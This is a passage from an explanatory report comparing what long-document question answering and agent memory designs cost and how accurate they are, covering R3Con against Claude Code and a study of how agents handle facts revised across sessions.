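*Realize What Matters* reports that running R3Con on all of CorpusQA's 1-million-token set cost $439, or about $1.33 for each of the 329 questions. On the same questions, Claude Code cost $1,625 with Sonnet 5 (about $4.94 per question) and $1,714 with Sonnet 4.6 (about $5.21). R3Con and Claude Code with Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate.

R3Con costs less because its fixed procedure makes a cheap model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, accurate enough. The savings don't come from reading less, since R3Con reads every document three times, or about 2.7 million tokens per question. At Sonnet 5's list price, that input alone would cost $5.43 without caching, more than Claude Code's total cost.

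R3Con may not need its second round of summaries, which made little difference to accuracy. Adding a third round raised the total cost to $574, so each round seems to cost about $135, and dropping the second should bring the total down to about $300. But an analyst with many questions about the same reports would have to pay for the full procedure for each one.

### Memory when the facts change

Reusing old notes or passages is risky if the facts have since changed. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested this on agents doing customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In the hardest tasks, a user and the agent agree on something, such as a refund amount, and revise it in a later session. The agent then has to act on the latest version.

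The comparison covered an embedding search over past sessions, a summary that the model rewrites after each session, a store of facts in which new values overwrite old ones, and a replay of the whole history. The costs below are for GPT-4.1-mini on the easiest customer-support tasks and include maintaining the memory. The success rates are for revised facts and cover GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in all three kinds of work.

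| Memory | Cost per 1,000 sessions | Success with revised facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.46 | 0–5% |
| Store of facts | $0.66 | 70–100% |
| Retrieval | $0.73 | 30–95% |
| Rewritten summary | $0.95 | 80–100% |
| Whole history | $1.26 | 100% |

Retrieval was the least reliable because it can return the old and new values together without showing which is current. In an earlier run with GPT-4.1-mini, the agent acted on the latest value in only 30 of the 55 cases where the search had found it. Adding retrieval to the store of facts made the store less accurate because it brought back outdated values. The problem persists with newer models. In a customer-support check with Claude Sonnet 5, retrieval succeeded 75% of the time, while the summary and the store of facts succeeded every time.

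Rewriting can make a running memory lose facts, but it helps when the old facts are wrong. The analyst would also have to deal with wrong facts if the corpus contained several years of reports and a company had restated its earlier revenue. A search could return both figures, and the model would need their dates to choose between them.

Mishra and Mishra conclude that replaying the whole history is never economical, because other memories gave 2.7 to 3.9 times as much improvement per dollar. But all these costs are tiny. On customer-support tasks with revised facts, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded 93% of the time with the store of facts and 100% with the whole history. At the prices in the table, using the whole history costs about one cent more per failure avoided, and a wrong refund would usually cost far more than that. The balance would change with longer histories, because the agent rereads the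 entire history in every session.
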